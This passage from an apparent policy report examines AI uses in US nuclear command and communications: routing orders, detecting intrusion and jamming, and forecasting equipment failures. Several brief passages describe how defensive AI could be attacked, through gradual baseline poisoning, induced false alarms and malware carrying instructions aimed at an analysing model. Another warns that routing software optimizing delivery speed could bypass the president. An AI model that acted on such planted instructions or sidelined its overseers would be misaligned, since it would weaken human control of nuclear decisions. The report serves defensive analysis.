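The last three steps are ordinary optimization. In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. The method adds the distances along a path, whereas the chances of delivery over each link have to be multiplied. Taking the negative logarithm of each chance turns the product into a sum, so the cable's 95 percent becomes 0.051 and the radio link's 80 percent becomes 0.223. The path with the smallest total is the most likely to deliver. The limits on delay and compromise make the problem harder, though still manageable for a network of a few hundred links.

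Updating the path doesn't require machine learning either. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, designed a network to survive a nuclear attack. Each station would forward a message along whichever working route its recent records showed to be quickest. Internet routers also follow fixed rules to send data around failed links.

Machine learning could help with the first step, estimating the state of each link. Preziotti and colleagues did this with simple statistics. Each teletype character ended with a bit that was always 1, so a 0 in that position had to be an error. Equipment aboard a submarine could therefore measure the link's error rate without knowing what the message said. The researchers then used a curve fitted to earlier measurements to convert that rate into the chance that an order would have gotten through. A machine-learning program could combine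 many more clues, such as signal strength, time of day, solar activity and reports of nuclear explosions.

Such a program would get little feedback from submarines, which stay hidden by not transmitting. In the 1980s, onboard recorders saved the measurements on tape for analysis ashore, and in 2018 the U.S. Navy was still developing tools to shorten the wait for results after a mission. If data on whether a message arrived come days or weeks later, the program can use them to improve its general estimates, but not to correct a bad choice during an attack. The measurements are also made in peacetime, so a machine-learning program would need something like the Johns Hopkins simulation, which Preziotti and colleagues used to extend their measurements to wartime conditions.

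The chance of compromise is harder to estimate than the chance of delivery, because an intruder who copies traffic may not cause any errors. The router would have to get that estimate from the network's intrusion-detection software.

The system's existing pathways may be hard to map. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, telling Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months. But Hyten said he could not effectively explain why, because engineers had built the system 50 years earlier from different kinds of pathways and structures. The services also choose their own methods for calculating how reliably crews receive and act on orders, so the figures available to a router may not be comparable.

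### Why sending every copy is hard to beat

Suppose three independent links have 90, 80 and 70 percent chances of delivering an order. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

| Method | Chance that the order arrives |
|---|---|
| Best single link | 90% |
| Best two links | 98% |
| All three links | 99.4% |
| One link, with perfect advance knowledge of which links will work | 99.4% |

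Sending an order on all three links reduces failures from one order in 10 to about one in 167. The last row shows the most AI could achieve by choosing a single link. Even with perfect predictions, AI could not deliver an order when all three links fail, and in every other case sending on all three would also deliver it.

The same argument applies to speed. If a command center sends an order over every link, the first copy to arrive has taken the fastest path, and nobody had to predict it. For a short order that is easy to copy, a router that picks one path can at best match the speed of the present method, and it would be slower if its estimate were wrong.

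### Where choosing a path still helps

The 99.4 percent figure depends on the links failing independently, which is unlikely in a nuclear war. Explosions disturb the upper atmosphere and can weaken many radio links at once. One part of the Johns Hopkins simulation was built to calculate this effect. Cables can also share weak points. CSIS describes copper lines that feed into fiber-optic cables at telecommunications hubs, so two apparently separate circuits may pass through the same building.

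If there is a 5 percent chance of an event that disables all three links, and they otherwise work as before, the chance of delivery falls to 94.4 percent. Adding a fourth link that delivers 90 percent of the time, but fails in the same event, raises it only to 94.9 percent. A fourth link that delivers just half the time, but is unaffected by the event, raises it to 97.2 percent. Software that tracked shared weaknesses could help commanders decide which link to repair first or where to send a relay aircraft. The Navy has used ordinary simulation for a similar purpose. Czajkowski and Peri list the best operating areas for a relay aircraft among the questions their model had been used to answer.

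After an attack, the prepared list of links might be badly out of date. Hays suggests that AI could assess the damage and recommend rerouting communications through unexpected or underused equipment. This could improve on sending copies over every link on the list, because it would add paths the planners had not considered.

Limited capacity is another reason to choose a path for each message. At 50 bits a second and seven bits per character, a link carries about seven characters a second. A 200-character order takes 28 seconds, but a 20,000-character status report would occupy the link for 47 minutes. Satellites carry far more, but Hays points out that the AEHF satellites mainly serve conventional forces in practice, so a nuclear crisis during a conventional war could create competition for them. A fixed rule can put the president's order first, so routing software would be more useful for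 the longer traffic behind it, such as warning data, force reports and conference calls.

A transmission can also reveal the sender's location. This matters less to a submarine that only listens, and one of the Navy's aims for its VLF upgrade in 2018 was to deliver more traffic to submarines without making them risk exposing a mast. It matters a great deal to an airborne command post or a relay aircraft. The third link in the example could be an aircraft that has to survive to relay later orders. Keeping it silent would lower the chance of delivery from 99.4 to 98 percent. Software can calculate that loss, but a commander has to decide whether protecting the aircraft is worth it.

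### When rerouting leaves out a commander

Hays warns that software that automatically changes communication paths could inadvertently bypass key decision-makers. He calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, meaning that power passes to someone else without anyone deciding that it should. He also warns that the software could accidentally isolate a command post.

For example, the president might be aboard an E-4B with a slow, unreliable connection. Routing software designed to get warning reports quickly to a working command post marks the aircraft as unreachable and sends the reports to STRATCOM's center in Nebraska. Each report arrives on time, so the software registers no fault. But the officers in Nebraska now have more recent information than the president. Although they have no authority to order a nuclear strike, they may start moving forces or discarding options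 before the president has seen the reports.

The fault is in the software's goal. Delivery speed is easy to measure, but the software will protect the president's part in the process only if someone makes that a requirement. Designers could give it a list of people who must receive each kind of message and have it alert an operator when it cannot reach one of them. A person would then decide whether to use a substitute. The list should cover orders to stop as well as orders to launch.

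Such a rule should not delay an order that is already valid. If the software waited for a missing commander to confirm receipt, an enemy could stop a launch order by cutting that commander's link, and the system would fail the "always" half of its standard. It would be safer to send the order and raise the alarm at the same time. The case is harder if the president is missing before any order exists, because only people following the legal line of succession can settle who has authority.

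Another safeguard would be to let the software add links to the standard list for orders but never remove any. A bad estimate could then waste capacity but not leave an order dependent on a single broken link. Hays recommends adversarial testing and independent audits for AI in NC3 generally. For routing, testers could cut links without warning during exercises and record who lost contact and how soon anyone noticed.

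### Lessons from conventional networks

The Pentagon has two large projects to connect its conventional forces in similar ways. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is meant to link sensors, command posts and weapons across all the services. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) uses cloud computing and mesh networks, in which each station can relay messages for the others, so traffic can go around a lost station. Hays considers both projects' tools relevant to NC3, but CJADC2 focuses on conventional operations, and ABMS is not formally part of nuclear operations.

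The mathematics of routing is the same for conventional and nuclear messages, since finding a way around a destroyed relay does not depend on what the message contains. Experience with the reliability of conventional messaging is less transferable. Conventional units exchange messages all day, usually acknowledge them, and can often resend a lost one, so developers have plenty of data and many errors do little harm. Developers have no comparable experience with orders to use nuclear weapons, and the submarines that receive them may be unable to reply.

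Certification is a further obstacle. Satellites such as AEHF have gone through a formal process meant to ensure that they work exactly as designed, even under attack. A mesh network forms new paths as it operates, possibly through commercial equipment, so examiners cannot test every path in advance. Hays finds that the military is deploying such networks faster than it is working out how to certify them.

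The two kinds of network also have different aims. ABMS is supposed to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and skipping a slow headquarters may sometimes be a good way to do that. In nuclear command, software that had learned to skip headquarters could cause the failure Hays describes.

### The evidence grade

AI that chooses paths for nuclear orders is graded "suggested". Neuman described how he would envision it but named no program, developer or date. Hays reports that the design of AEHF's replacement, Evolved Strategic SATCOM, allows AI to be added later. That would make a routing tool easier to install, but it is not evidence that anyone is building one. Sending copies of a message over many links and forwarding them automatically are established practices that do not depend on AI.

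A budget entry or solicitation for machine-learning software that estimates the state of NC3 links would raise the grade to "funded or solicited". One could appear under the U.S. Navy's program for measuring how well orders reach its submarines. That program already collects the kind of data such software would need. The Navy requested $6.8 million for it in fiscal 2019, including money for automated data collection and a new cybersecurity assessment.

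## Defending the networks against intrusion and jamming

Routing software can avoid a compromised link only after something else has detected the intruder. Detection in NC3 is becoming easier and more necessary as digital networks replace equipment that was hard to reach from outside.

### Old computers and new networks

Until 2019, a command system that served ICBMs, bombers and tanker aircraft ran on 1970s computers and eight-inch floppy disks, according to HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day*. On the same March 2025 panel as Neuman, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said he often heard jokes about the disks, but "they weren't getting hacked" (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Next-Generation NC3*, 2025).

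A remote hacker cannot reach a computer that has no outside connection, so an attacker would need an insider, a tampered part or an infected maintenance tool. In one such attack, the Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers were not on the internet.

An intruder in old equipment could also go unnoticed, because a 1970s computer may keep no useful record of who used it or what commands it received. *Providing Cyber Situational Awareness on Defense Platform Networks* describes military platforms that cannot show when they are under cyberattack or when an intruder may control one of their subsystems. It recommends monitoring their internal networks, because redesigning the platforms would take much more time and money.

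Digital equipment can record every connection and send the records to a center that compares them across many sites. But an intruder can also use the connections between those sites. In Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, called the cyber threat "probably the largest concern" for NC3. He still wanted a "digital backbone" because it would let the Air Force upgrade its systems ahead of new threats.

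That argument depends on the upgrades being delivered. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that repairs lagged far behind senior officials' awareness of the problem. It also warned that limiting the risk may mean giving up some new capabilities.

Gebara said that some current NC3 equipment has modern protection built in, some is hardly computerized, and some is older equipment with internet-style connections, to which the Air Force is adding protection. This last group is probably the most exposed, since outsiders have more ways to reach it and its designers did not plan for today's attacks.

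The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires the heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command, which defends military networks, to assess NC3 at least once a year. The requirement ends on December 31, 2032, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The Air Force will probably still be running Minuteman and Sentinel equipment side by side when it expires.

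### What officials have said about AI

Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command told the March 2025 panel that AI could find trends in past data. Most of her answer concerned maintenance, but she added that finding trends in cybersecurity data or adversaries' activity could help decision-makers and protect communication channels. Trevithick, who noted that she made the remark in passing, suggested that the same idea could apply to the radio spectrum.

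Neuman said planners of the future NC3 were "looking at the latest and greatest technology in AI". He then immediately asked how to defend the networks against cyberattacks, but did not describe a tool for doing so.

In his October 2024 speech, Cotton called cybersecurity "the linchpin of IT superiority" and said STRATCOM must build it into every new system and add it to old ones. He called AI a "force multiplier" for these goals but described no AI tool for network defense. His 2025 statement to Congress did call for using AI for that purpose.

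### Where the money is going

Cyber Command has the largest relevant program. It requested $138 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The request covers attack and intelligence as well as defense, and the published description does not mention NC3. The defensive work includes faster analysis of malicious software, automated use of intelligence and standardized reports. The command expects the program to shrink to $47 million by fiscal 2030.

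In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command told the Senate that the command was investing in AI to improve threat detection, response times and prediction on the military's warfighting networks. Rudd said many of its AI pilot projects were already affecting operations, but did not say which were defensive. Cyber Command supports STRATCOM and defends systems that provide warning, so its AI tools could plausibly be used in NC3.

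Other Pentagon offices are paying for similar research. Hays reports that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is developing autonomous software agents to defend critical networks, though the DARPA page he cites dates from 2021. In December 2025 the Air Force asked for better monitoring of individual computers, automation and predictive analysis, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks industry for autonomous intelligence gathering and command and control* (2025). Another Air Force research call is closer to the nuclear mission. Its long list of interests includes AI in cyberspace and, as separate items, global strike and command, control and communications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force wants cyber warfare and cyber security technologies*.

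STRATCOM's own contracts are less clear about AI. GDIT (2025), part of General Dynamics, announced a $1.5 billion contract to modernize the command's information technology. The company said it would apply AI to STRATCOM's data to help leaders act quickly. It listed its cyber defenses separately and did not say that they would use AI, though they could. These defenses include "zero trust", which means checking users and devices repeatedly instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

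In May 2026 the Air Force's NC3 office invited new companies to join a pool of potential suppliers but did not request a specific product, according to Govly's *NC3 Advanced Concepts BAA Vendor Onboarding RFI* (2026). SamSearch, which summarizes federal notices, lists a notice from Offutt Air Force Base seeking cybersecurity support for NC3. The summary mentions expert staff but no AI tool.

### Finding an intruder

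Conventional security software compares traffic with a library of known attacks, so it can miss new ones. Anomaly detection instead flags departures from the network's normal behavior.

To build an anomaly detector, developers collect weeks or months of records showing which machines connect, when, how much data they exchange and which commands they send. If a radar site usually sends a command center between 900 and 1,100 messages an hour, an hour with 1,600 messages would get a high anomaly score. So would a single message to a machine the site had never contacted. The software can also score encrypted traffic, because it can still measure the messages' timing, size and destination.

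This method should work better on NC3 networks than on office networks, because many NC3 links carry the same kinds of messages between the same machines, while office workers visit new websites and connect new devices every day. But the records come from peacetime. In a crisis, staffs hold more conferences, commanders move to backup sites and units report their status more often. The method may therefore flag legitimate traffic as suspicious when that traffic matters most. Exercises can supply some examples of crisis traffic, but only for the kinds of crisis that planners anticipated.

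An intruder may also have been in the network when developers recorded the "normal" traffic used to train a detector, which could then treat the intruder's traffic as ordinary. Sutton (2026) told the House in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were placing disruptive tools inside American critical infrastructure ahead of a possible conflict, and that some persisted after discovery.

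The next step is to rank the alerts. If each of NC3's roughly 250 systems produced six alerts a day, staff would have 1,500 to check. At ten minutes each, that would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. Software can rank an alert higher if the behavior is very unusual or the machine is important. FedScoop's *DIU looks to automate cyberthreat detection for military IT networks* describes an earlier prototype for sorting alerts this way, backed by the Defense Innovation Unit.

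Someone then has to find the cause. The law on NC3 assessments distinguishes an "anomaly", which can be merely suspicious or abnormal, from an "intrusion", a malicious incident that has broken a system's security. Software of this kind finds anomalies, many of which will turn out to be a failing radio, a new program or a technician working an unusual shift. As in missile warning, most alarms will be false because real attacks are rare.

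### Alerting a person or disconnecting equipment

A false alarm can do much more harm if the software disconnects equipment by itself than if it only alerts an operator.

In an example with invented numbers, a detector examines 60,000 connections a day on a link that carries orders and wrongly flags one in 10,000, or six a day. If each mistake shuts the link for ten minutes while staff check and restore it, the link is down for an hour a day and available 95.8 percent of the time.

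An office could probably tolerate a link that was down 4.2 percent of the time, since people can resend email ten minutes later. In NC3, it would mean a 4.2 percent chance that the link was down when the president gave an order. The link would also miss the 96 percent minimum that STRATCOM sets for the radio link from aircraft to missile silos, even before counting broken equipment or real attacks.

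Small changes in the design make a large difference:

| Case | Time down per day | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Six mistakes, ten minutes each | 1 hour | 95.8% |
| Mistakes ten times rarer | 6 minutes | 99.6% |
| Six mistakes, link restored after ten seconds | 1 minute | 99.93% |
| Ten times as many mistakes, ten minutes each | 10 hours | 58.3% |

Restoring the link after ten seconds also lets a real intruder back in. The last row is a guess at what might happen in a crisis, when traffic no longer resembles the training data. An average measured over a quiet year would not reveal that problem.

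If four links failed independently, each for a random hour a day, all four would be down together for about 95 seconds a year. But a detector that all four shared could shut them down at the same moment. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The cause was an ordinary programming error, but the incident shows how a defensive product installed everywhere can become a shared weakness.

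NC3 has already had an outage about as long as the one in the example. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour, which the Air Force blamed on a badly seated circuit card. A system that automatically disconnected part of the network by mistake could have much the same effect.

Instead of shutting a link, software could block one suspicious account, isolate one workstation, or refuse a type of command the link has never carried. Designers could also forbid it to disconnect the last working path to any unit. Automatic isolation seems reasonable for an office computer at STRATCOM's headquarters, but on a link that carries the president's orders, software should alert a person and leave the link up. Sutton favors a similar division of work for cyber staff generally, with AI taking over lower-risk tasks so that specialists can concentrate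 on difficult ones.

### Jamming and false signals

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and spoofing sends the receiver a false signal meant to pass as real. Detecting either is much like detecting an intruder on a network. Software learns the usual strength, direction and timing of signals at a receiver, then flags changes.

Comparing the radio energy a receiver picks up with the number of messages it decodes narrows down the cause of a disruption. If the energy rises while the number of decoded messages falls, something is probably interfering. If both fall, the transmitter may have failed or the signal may have faded. Interference can come from hostile jamming, a solar storm or a friendly radio on the wrong frequency. Machine learning could help identify the source by comparing the disturbance with recordings of disturbances whose causes are known. It would have little data for comparison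 after a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere, because the last such tests took place in 1962.

Spoofing is a threat even though authentication codes should stop a forged order. Rose described GPS as part of NC3 partly because it synchronizes networks. An attacker who broadcast a false GPS time could disrupt a link without breaking into it.

A receiver can check for false GPS signals in two ways that don't need AI. The first is to compare GPS time with its own clock. If the two normally drift apart by less than 0.1 microsecond an hour, a sudden jump of 10 microseconds would be obvious. An attacker could stay under that limit by shifting the time only 0.05 microsecond an hour, but would then need 200 hours, or more than eight days, to reach the same error. The second is to check where the signals come from, since real ones arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones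 often come from a single transmitter.

Hays argues that AI could detect jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks and recover from them faster than people could. Automatic recovery is easier to justify on a radio link than on a computer network if it only means changing frequency, which is quick to undo. However, both ends of the link must change together, and a submarine keeping radio silence cannot confirm that it has switched.

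STRATCOM would be a logical place for such a tool. Cotton said in the October 2024 speech that the command opened a center in 2023 to lead the Pentagon's operations in the radio spectrum, but he did not describe any AI system there.

### Attacks on the defensive software

A defensive AI model gives attackers a new target. Sutton warned that AI models are vulnerable from the initial training data to final use. Hays wants NC3's models to meet the highest testing standards and staff to keep monitoring them for odd behavior.

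An intruder could gradually shift a detection model's baseline for normal traffic. Suppose the model updates its baseline every week, and the intruder increases the traffic by 1 percent a week. No single week looks alarming, but after a year the traffic is 68 percent higher (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68). Comparing traffic with the original baseline would expose the change, and a person could approve each update before the model uses it.

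An attacker could also set off false alarms. If the software only alerts people, false alarms waste their time and may teach them to ignore its alerts. If the software can disconnect a link, the attacker can use it to cut off communications without taking control of the link.

Cyber Command's AI program includes language models and agents. A model that analyzes malicious software reads material written by an enemy, which could contain instructions meant for the model. Any agent with permission to change a network would need strict limits on how it could act on what it read.

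Fixed rules avoid some of these problems. Because much NC3 traffic is regular, engineers could list which machines may exchange which messages, and block or flag everything else. An attacker could not change the list by gradually altering the traffic. The list would miss an intruder who misused permitted messages, so there is still a case for using machine learning alongside the rules.

### Whether people are fast enough

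The strongest argument against this caution is that attackers use AI too. Sutton told the House in April 2026 that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations. She cited a February 2026 Google report that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. She also said North Koreans had used AI to create fake identities and get jobs at Western companies. Anomaly detection could be valuable against such insiders, because they log in with genuine passwords and only their behavior can reveal them.

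Cyber Command argues in its budget documents that its staff must find and answer threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". On a large network, for example, if a malicious program doubles the number of infected computers every minute, one infected computer will become 1,024 during a ten-minute human check. Software that isolated the first computer within seconds would prevent nearly all of those infections.

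The argument for automated isolation is weaker for a single link between a command center and a missile field, because cutting that link may be what the attacker wants. Evidence that attackers use AI widely also does not show how quickly they could get through networks as restricted as those in NC3. The speed of attacks is a good reason to automate detection and the isolation of replaceable computers, but a poor reason to let software cut the paths that carry orders.

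Faster detection also does not establish who is responsible. Gebara said that during the Cold War only one country could have attacked NC3, and such an attack would probably have been the prelude to a large nuclear strike. Now several countries might be able to do it, and the United States may not be able to identify the attacker in time. The intruder might also be spying, with no plan to attack. Hays ranks AI uses in NC3 by risk, with flagging anomalies for operators in the lowest group and spoofing detection that automatically triggers retaliation in the highest.

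### The evidence grades

AI for defending military networks in general counts as "funded or solicited" because Cyber Command has requested money for a described program. Some of it may already be fielded, but Rudd did not say whether the pilot projects that were affecting operations involved network defense.

The use of AI to defend NC3 networks is graded "suggested", though it is probably in development. Cotton called for it, Neuman said planners were looking at it, and Davis mentioned machine learning for spotting intrusions. The grade would rise to "said to be in development" if STRATCOM confirmed that its Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, a project to record activity on NC3 networks, includes a machine-learning detector. The use of AI to detect jamming is also graded "suggested", based on Hays's proposal.

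## Predicting failures and maintaining old equipment

A worn-out part can cut a nuclear command link, just as an intruder can. Colonel Ryan Rose was mainly addressing this problem when she spoke of AI finding trends in past data. In remarks quoted by Trevithick, she proposed using those trends to service her organization's systems before they failed, plan upgrades and reduce the risk of "unexpected interruptions". Engineers call this predictive maintenance. The older methods are to fix equipment after it breaks or to service it on a fixed schedule, regardless of its condition.

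Rose did not name a program. She was a deputy director for military communications and navigation at Space Systems Command, so "our systems" probably meant satellites and their ground stations. Technicians can replace parts in a ground station, but they normally can't reach a satellite in orbit. Predicting a satellite's failure would mainly help planners decide when to launch a replacement.

The most detailed public plan of this kind is for the Minuteman III missile fleet. The fleet contains some NC3 equipment, including the terminals that receive orders in the launch control centers, but a tool for maintaining missiles would not necessarily cover the rest of the command system, such as satellites, radars and command aircraft.

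### One interface for 60 systems

On July 24, 2026, the Air Force published a notice asking companies about an AI agent that could bring together the missile fleet's data. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the program keeps key data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, and has no central way to manage them. Staff therefore spend many hours on jobs such as working out when parts may need replacing.

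For example, an engineer who suspects that a type of power supply is wearing out may need its design drawing from one system, its repair history from another and the number of spares from a third. The agent would collect this data in near real time and display it in one interface.

Matching records across databases may be the hardest part. One database might list a power supply by serial number, another by the silo it sits in, and a third by a part number that changed decades ago. If the software matches the records wrongly, it can give a healthy unit the history of a failing one.

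The Air Force acknowledged that earlier attempts to build a central system had failed "due to a range of challenges". Whether the new plan can succeed depends on what those challenges were. If incompatible formats were the main obstacle, a language model might overcome it, because it can extract data from both a scanned repair form and a database table. It would help much less if offices were unwilling to share their data or if technicians had never recorded some repairs.

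The Air Force wants the tool to reduce the manual work of compiling data by an amount it would negotiate with the contractor. The contractor could meet that target, which is sensible for an office tool, without preventing any equipment failures.

The first phase would use controlled unclassified information, which the government keeps from general release even though it is not secret. A later phase might add secret data. The Air Force proposed no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles.

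The notice is only a request for information. GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, a summary on a site that tracks federal contracts, describes it as market research that implies no funding or contract. The Air Force attached a statement of the work it expects to need, so the idea is more developed than a panel remark. GovDash lists a response deadline of October 8, 2026, but Breaking Defense reported one in August, so the Air Force may have extended it.

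No award for the agent seems to have followed by early December. *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract* (Singsit, 2026) reported a much larger award on December 1, for systems engineering and integration across the ICBM programs. Work that broad could include data tools, but nothing in its stated purpose connects it to the AI agent.

### Contracts for parts and records

*Air Wins DOW Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate project, a $31 million contract with the company Air, formerly Govini. Air's software is supposed to give the ICBM program offices in Utah a single view of their suppliers, so that they can find gaps and judge risks, including the risk that a manufacturer will stop making a critical part. The work runs until June 2029 and also supports purchasing for Sentinel.

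Govini has worked on Minuteman III since 2022. *Govini Extends Partnership with BAE Systems for Fourth Year* (Defence Industries, 2025), a company announcement, describes its software as a tool for program managers, engineers and equipment specialists. The software addresses whether anyone will still make a replacement when a part fails, rather than when the part will fail. Neither account of the work explains how much of the analysis relies on AI.

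Another Air Force project is more closely tied to NC3 but may not involve AI. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025), also a request for information, the service told companies that it intended to develop cloud software for the field maintenance of NC3 equipment, beginning with a few uses at Global Strike Command. The published description does not mention AI, but such a system could supply the organized failure records that a forecasting model needs.

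### An old missile that still works

Davis testified to the Senate in April 2026 that the Minuteman III had a 98 percent mission-capable rate. If that rate applies to the 400 deployed missiles, about eight are unavailable at any time, and even a perfect forecasting model could raise the rate by at most two percentage points.

The case for better forecasts rests on what could fail in the years ahead. Davis also reported 410 active "age-out risks" that could affect the availability of the weapon system. These are possible problems, and the total does not show how serious each one is. He blamed much of the difficulty on obsolete parts, shortages of materials and manufacturers that have left the business.

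The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and expected it to last 10 years. In 2021 it told Congress that the missile would reach the end of its life in 2036. Because Sentinel is late, officials are studying how to keep the old missile in service until 2050, and the program office considers this feasible, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Officials told GAO that the missile was performing well, but they were less sure about electrical equipment on the ground, where diodes, resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels.

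The high mission-capable rate can also hide problems in the equipment that supports the missiles. Five launch control centers share control of each squadron's 50 missiles, so a missile can remain ready while one of the centers that could command it is out of service. In Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, the three missile wings complain that their units went without the minimum essential equipment for more than two years. They say the supply system responded only when launch control centers could no longer perform their mission.

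A forecast would probably not have solved that problem, because the units had known about the shortage for two years. The wings also report that technicians must use exact part numbers even for cable clamps and packing material. Getting permission to use a substitute takes 30 days on average. A model that predicts a failure six weeks ahead would leave time for that approval, but would help little if no company makes the part and nobody has approved a substitute.

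### From repair records to a decision

Predictive maintenance starts with a record of how long parts have lasted. Suppose a base has 80 power supplies of the same type, all 20 years old, and records show that one in 10 fails within a year of reaching that age. The base should expect eight failures in the next year, but it cannot tell from this rate alone which units will fail.

Sensor readings from each power supply, such as its temperature or the steadiness of its voltage, can narrow the search for units likely to fail. A machine-learning program compares these readings with readings from units that later failed and estimates each one's risk of failure. Suppose eight of 80 units would fail, and the program flags 20 units that include six of those eight. The risk is then 30 percent for a flagged unit and about 3 percent for each of the other 60.

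The maintenance staff must then decide whether that risk justifies taking a unit out of service. If each failure takes a unit out of service for five days, and each inspection, including any repair, takes it out for one, the base would lose 40 days a year without a model. With one, it would lose 20 days to inspections and 10 to the two failures the model missed, for a total of 30. But if the model had to flag 40 units to catch the same six failures, the total would be 50 days, 10 more than without a model.

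| Approach | Days lost to inspections | Days lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Model flags 20 units | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model flags 40 units | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Inspect all 80 units | 80 | 0 | 80 |

An inspection costs a fifth as much as a failure, so it is worth doing only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of preventing one. That chance is 30 percent when the model flags 20 units, but falls to 15 percent when it flags 40. The model catches 75 percent of failures in both cases, so a developer who advertised only that figure would be accurate but would not show that only the version flagging 20 units is worth using.

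These totals count every lost day equally, which understates the case for Rose's proposal. Staff can schedule an inspection for a quiet day when the backup link is working, but a failure may happen during a crisis. If one unplanned day does as much harm as two planned days, the harm without a model equals 80 planned days. The model that flags 40 units would reduce that to 60, so it would then be worth using.

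Some failures are not preceded by a detectable trend. In 2010, an outage cut launch crews off from 50 missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the electronic queries that launch control centers send to check each missile got out of sync and jammed the channel. Data on the age of the badly seated circuit card would probably not have predicted the failure. A program monitoring for small timing errors might have detected a problem beforehand, if the loose card produced such errors.

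### Results from military aircraft

Most of the military's experience with predictive maintenance comes from vehicles, ships and especially aircraft. Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* reports one apparent success from a GAO audit, involving an Army aircraft. The head of the Army's aviation and missile command said that detecting a fault early may have prevented an accident, saving two lives and the aircraft.

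One such case could justify many unnecessary inspections. But a list of successes cannot show whether a program works overall, because that also depends on how often mechanics took apart healthy equipment and how many failures the software missed.

In 2002, the Pentagon told the services to begin using predictive maintenance, but they made limited progress for most of the next two decades, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022). At the time of the audit, the Pentagon was spending $90 billion a year to keep ships, aircraft and ground systems ready, mostly through scheduled maintenance or repairs after something broke. It had no firm plans for where to expand predictive maintenance or how to measure the results. The audit made 16 recommendations, according to Defense News (2022).

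The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, set out in 2022 to check whether selected projects had met their goals for cost and availability. It had to drop that question because the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* reports that they had not fully implemented it on any weapon system, and lists poor data and algorithms, workforce culture and limited funding among the causes.

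The services also had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintenance staff in 2021 than in 2007. This gives commanders a reason to want software that directs mechanics to the machines that need work, but the auditors found that overworked mechanics were slow to adopt it. A new tool adds work at first, because someone has to enter the data, learn the display and inspect equipment that still seems to run well.

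The early Air Force projects may also have had unusually favorable conditions. Airforce Technology reports that the service chose aircraft such as the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker partly because the people responsible for maintaining them had pushed for the change. An office that volunteers is more likely to keep good records and act on the forecasts than one that didn't ask for the tool.

Poor records can mislead a model even when there are plenty of them. Sandboxx's *Air Force underestimates aircraft maintenance delays, government watchdog finds* describes an Air Force system for tracking delays at repair depots that has no category for unplanned work. Staff often changed the target date after finishing a job, so many late jobs appeared to be on time. A model trained on those records could learn that unexpected repairs cause hardly any delay.

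Adoption has advanced since the 2022 audits. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that some Air Force programs were already using predictive maintenance, and that it was among the most popular uses of AI with the executives who manage weapons purchases. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* also includes better maintenance schedules and predictive analytics among its aims. These sources are good evidence that the Air Force is using the method, but they do not show how many failures it has prevented.

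### Small fleets and rare failures

The lessons from aircraft apply less well to nuclear command equipment that exists in very small numbers, because it produces few failures to learn from. If each silo, launch control center and command aircraft had one part that fails on average once in 50 years, then over 10 years the 450 Minuteman silos would produce about 90 failures, the 45 launch control centers about nine, and the four E-4B command aircraft probably one or none.

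The Minuteman fleet is one of the better places in the nuclear forces to try machine learning because its silos contain many copies of the same equipment, much of which runs around the clock. For the E-4B, developers could use records from other Boeing 747s for parts such as pumps, but the aircraft's special communications equipment has no civilian counterpart.

Other parts hardly ever operate. A rocket motor may sit in a silo for decades and burn only once. Officials told GAO that test flights are a critical source of data on the missile's reliability, but each flight also uses up scarce parts. In 2020 the defense secretary allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer test flights each year to save parts for later ones. The program now expects to need test flights until 2045, and Davis warned that test assemblies would become scarce.

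Even 20 flights without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. AI cannot make up for having so few flights, but engineers can learn something from laboratory tests, such as heating components to age them faster.

Predicting failures in old equipment also means forecasting beyond the range of the data. Suppose records show that a component's yearly chance of failure rose from 2 percent at age 50 to 3 percent at age 55. If the chance keeps rising by one percentage point every five years, it will reach 7 percent at age 75. If it keeps growing by half every five years, it will reach about 15 percent. Both forecasts fit the records. With 450 units in service, the first implies about 32 failures a year and the second about 68, so planners would need to know which was right before ordering spares.

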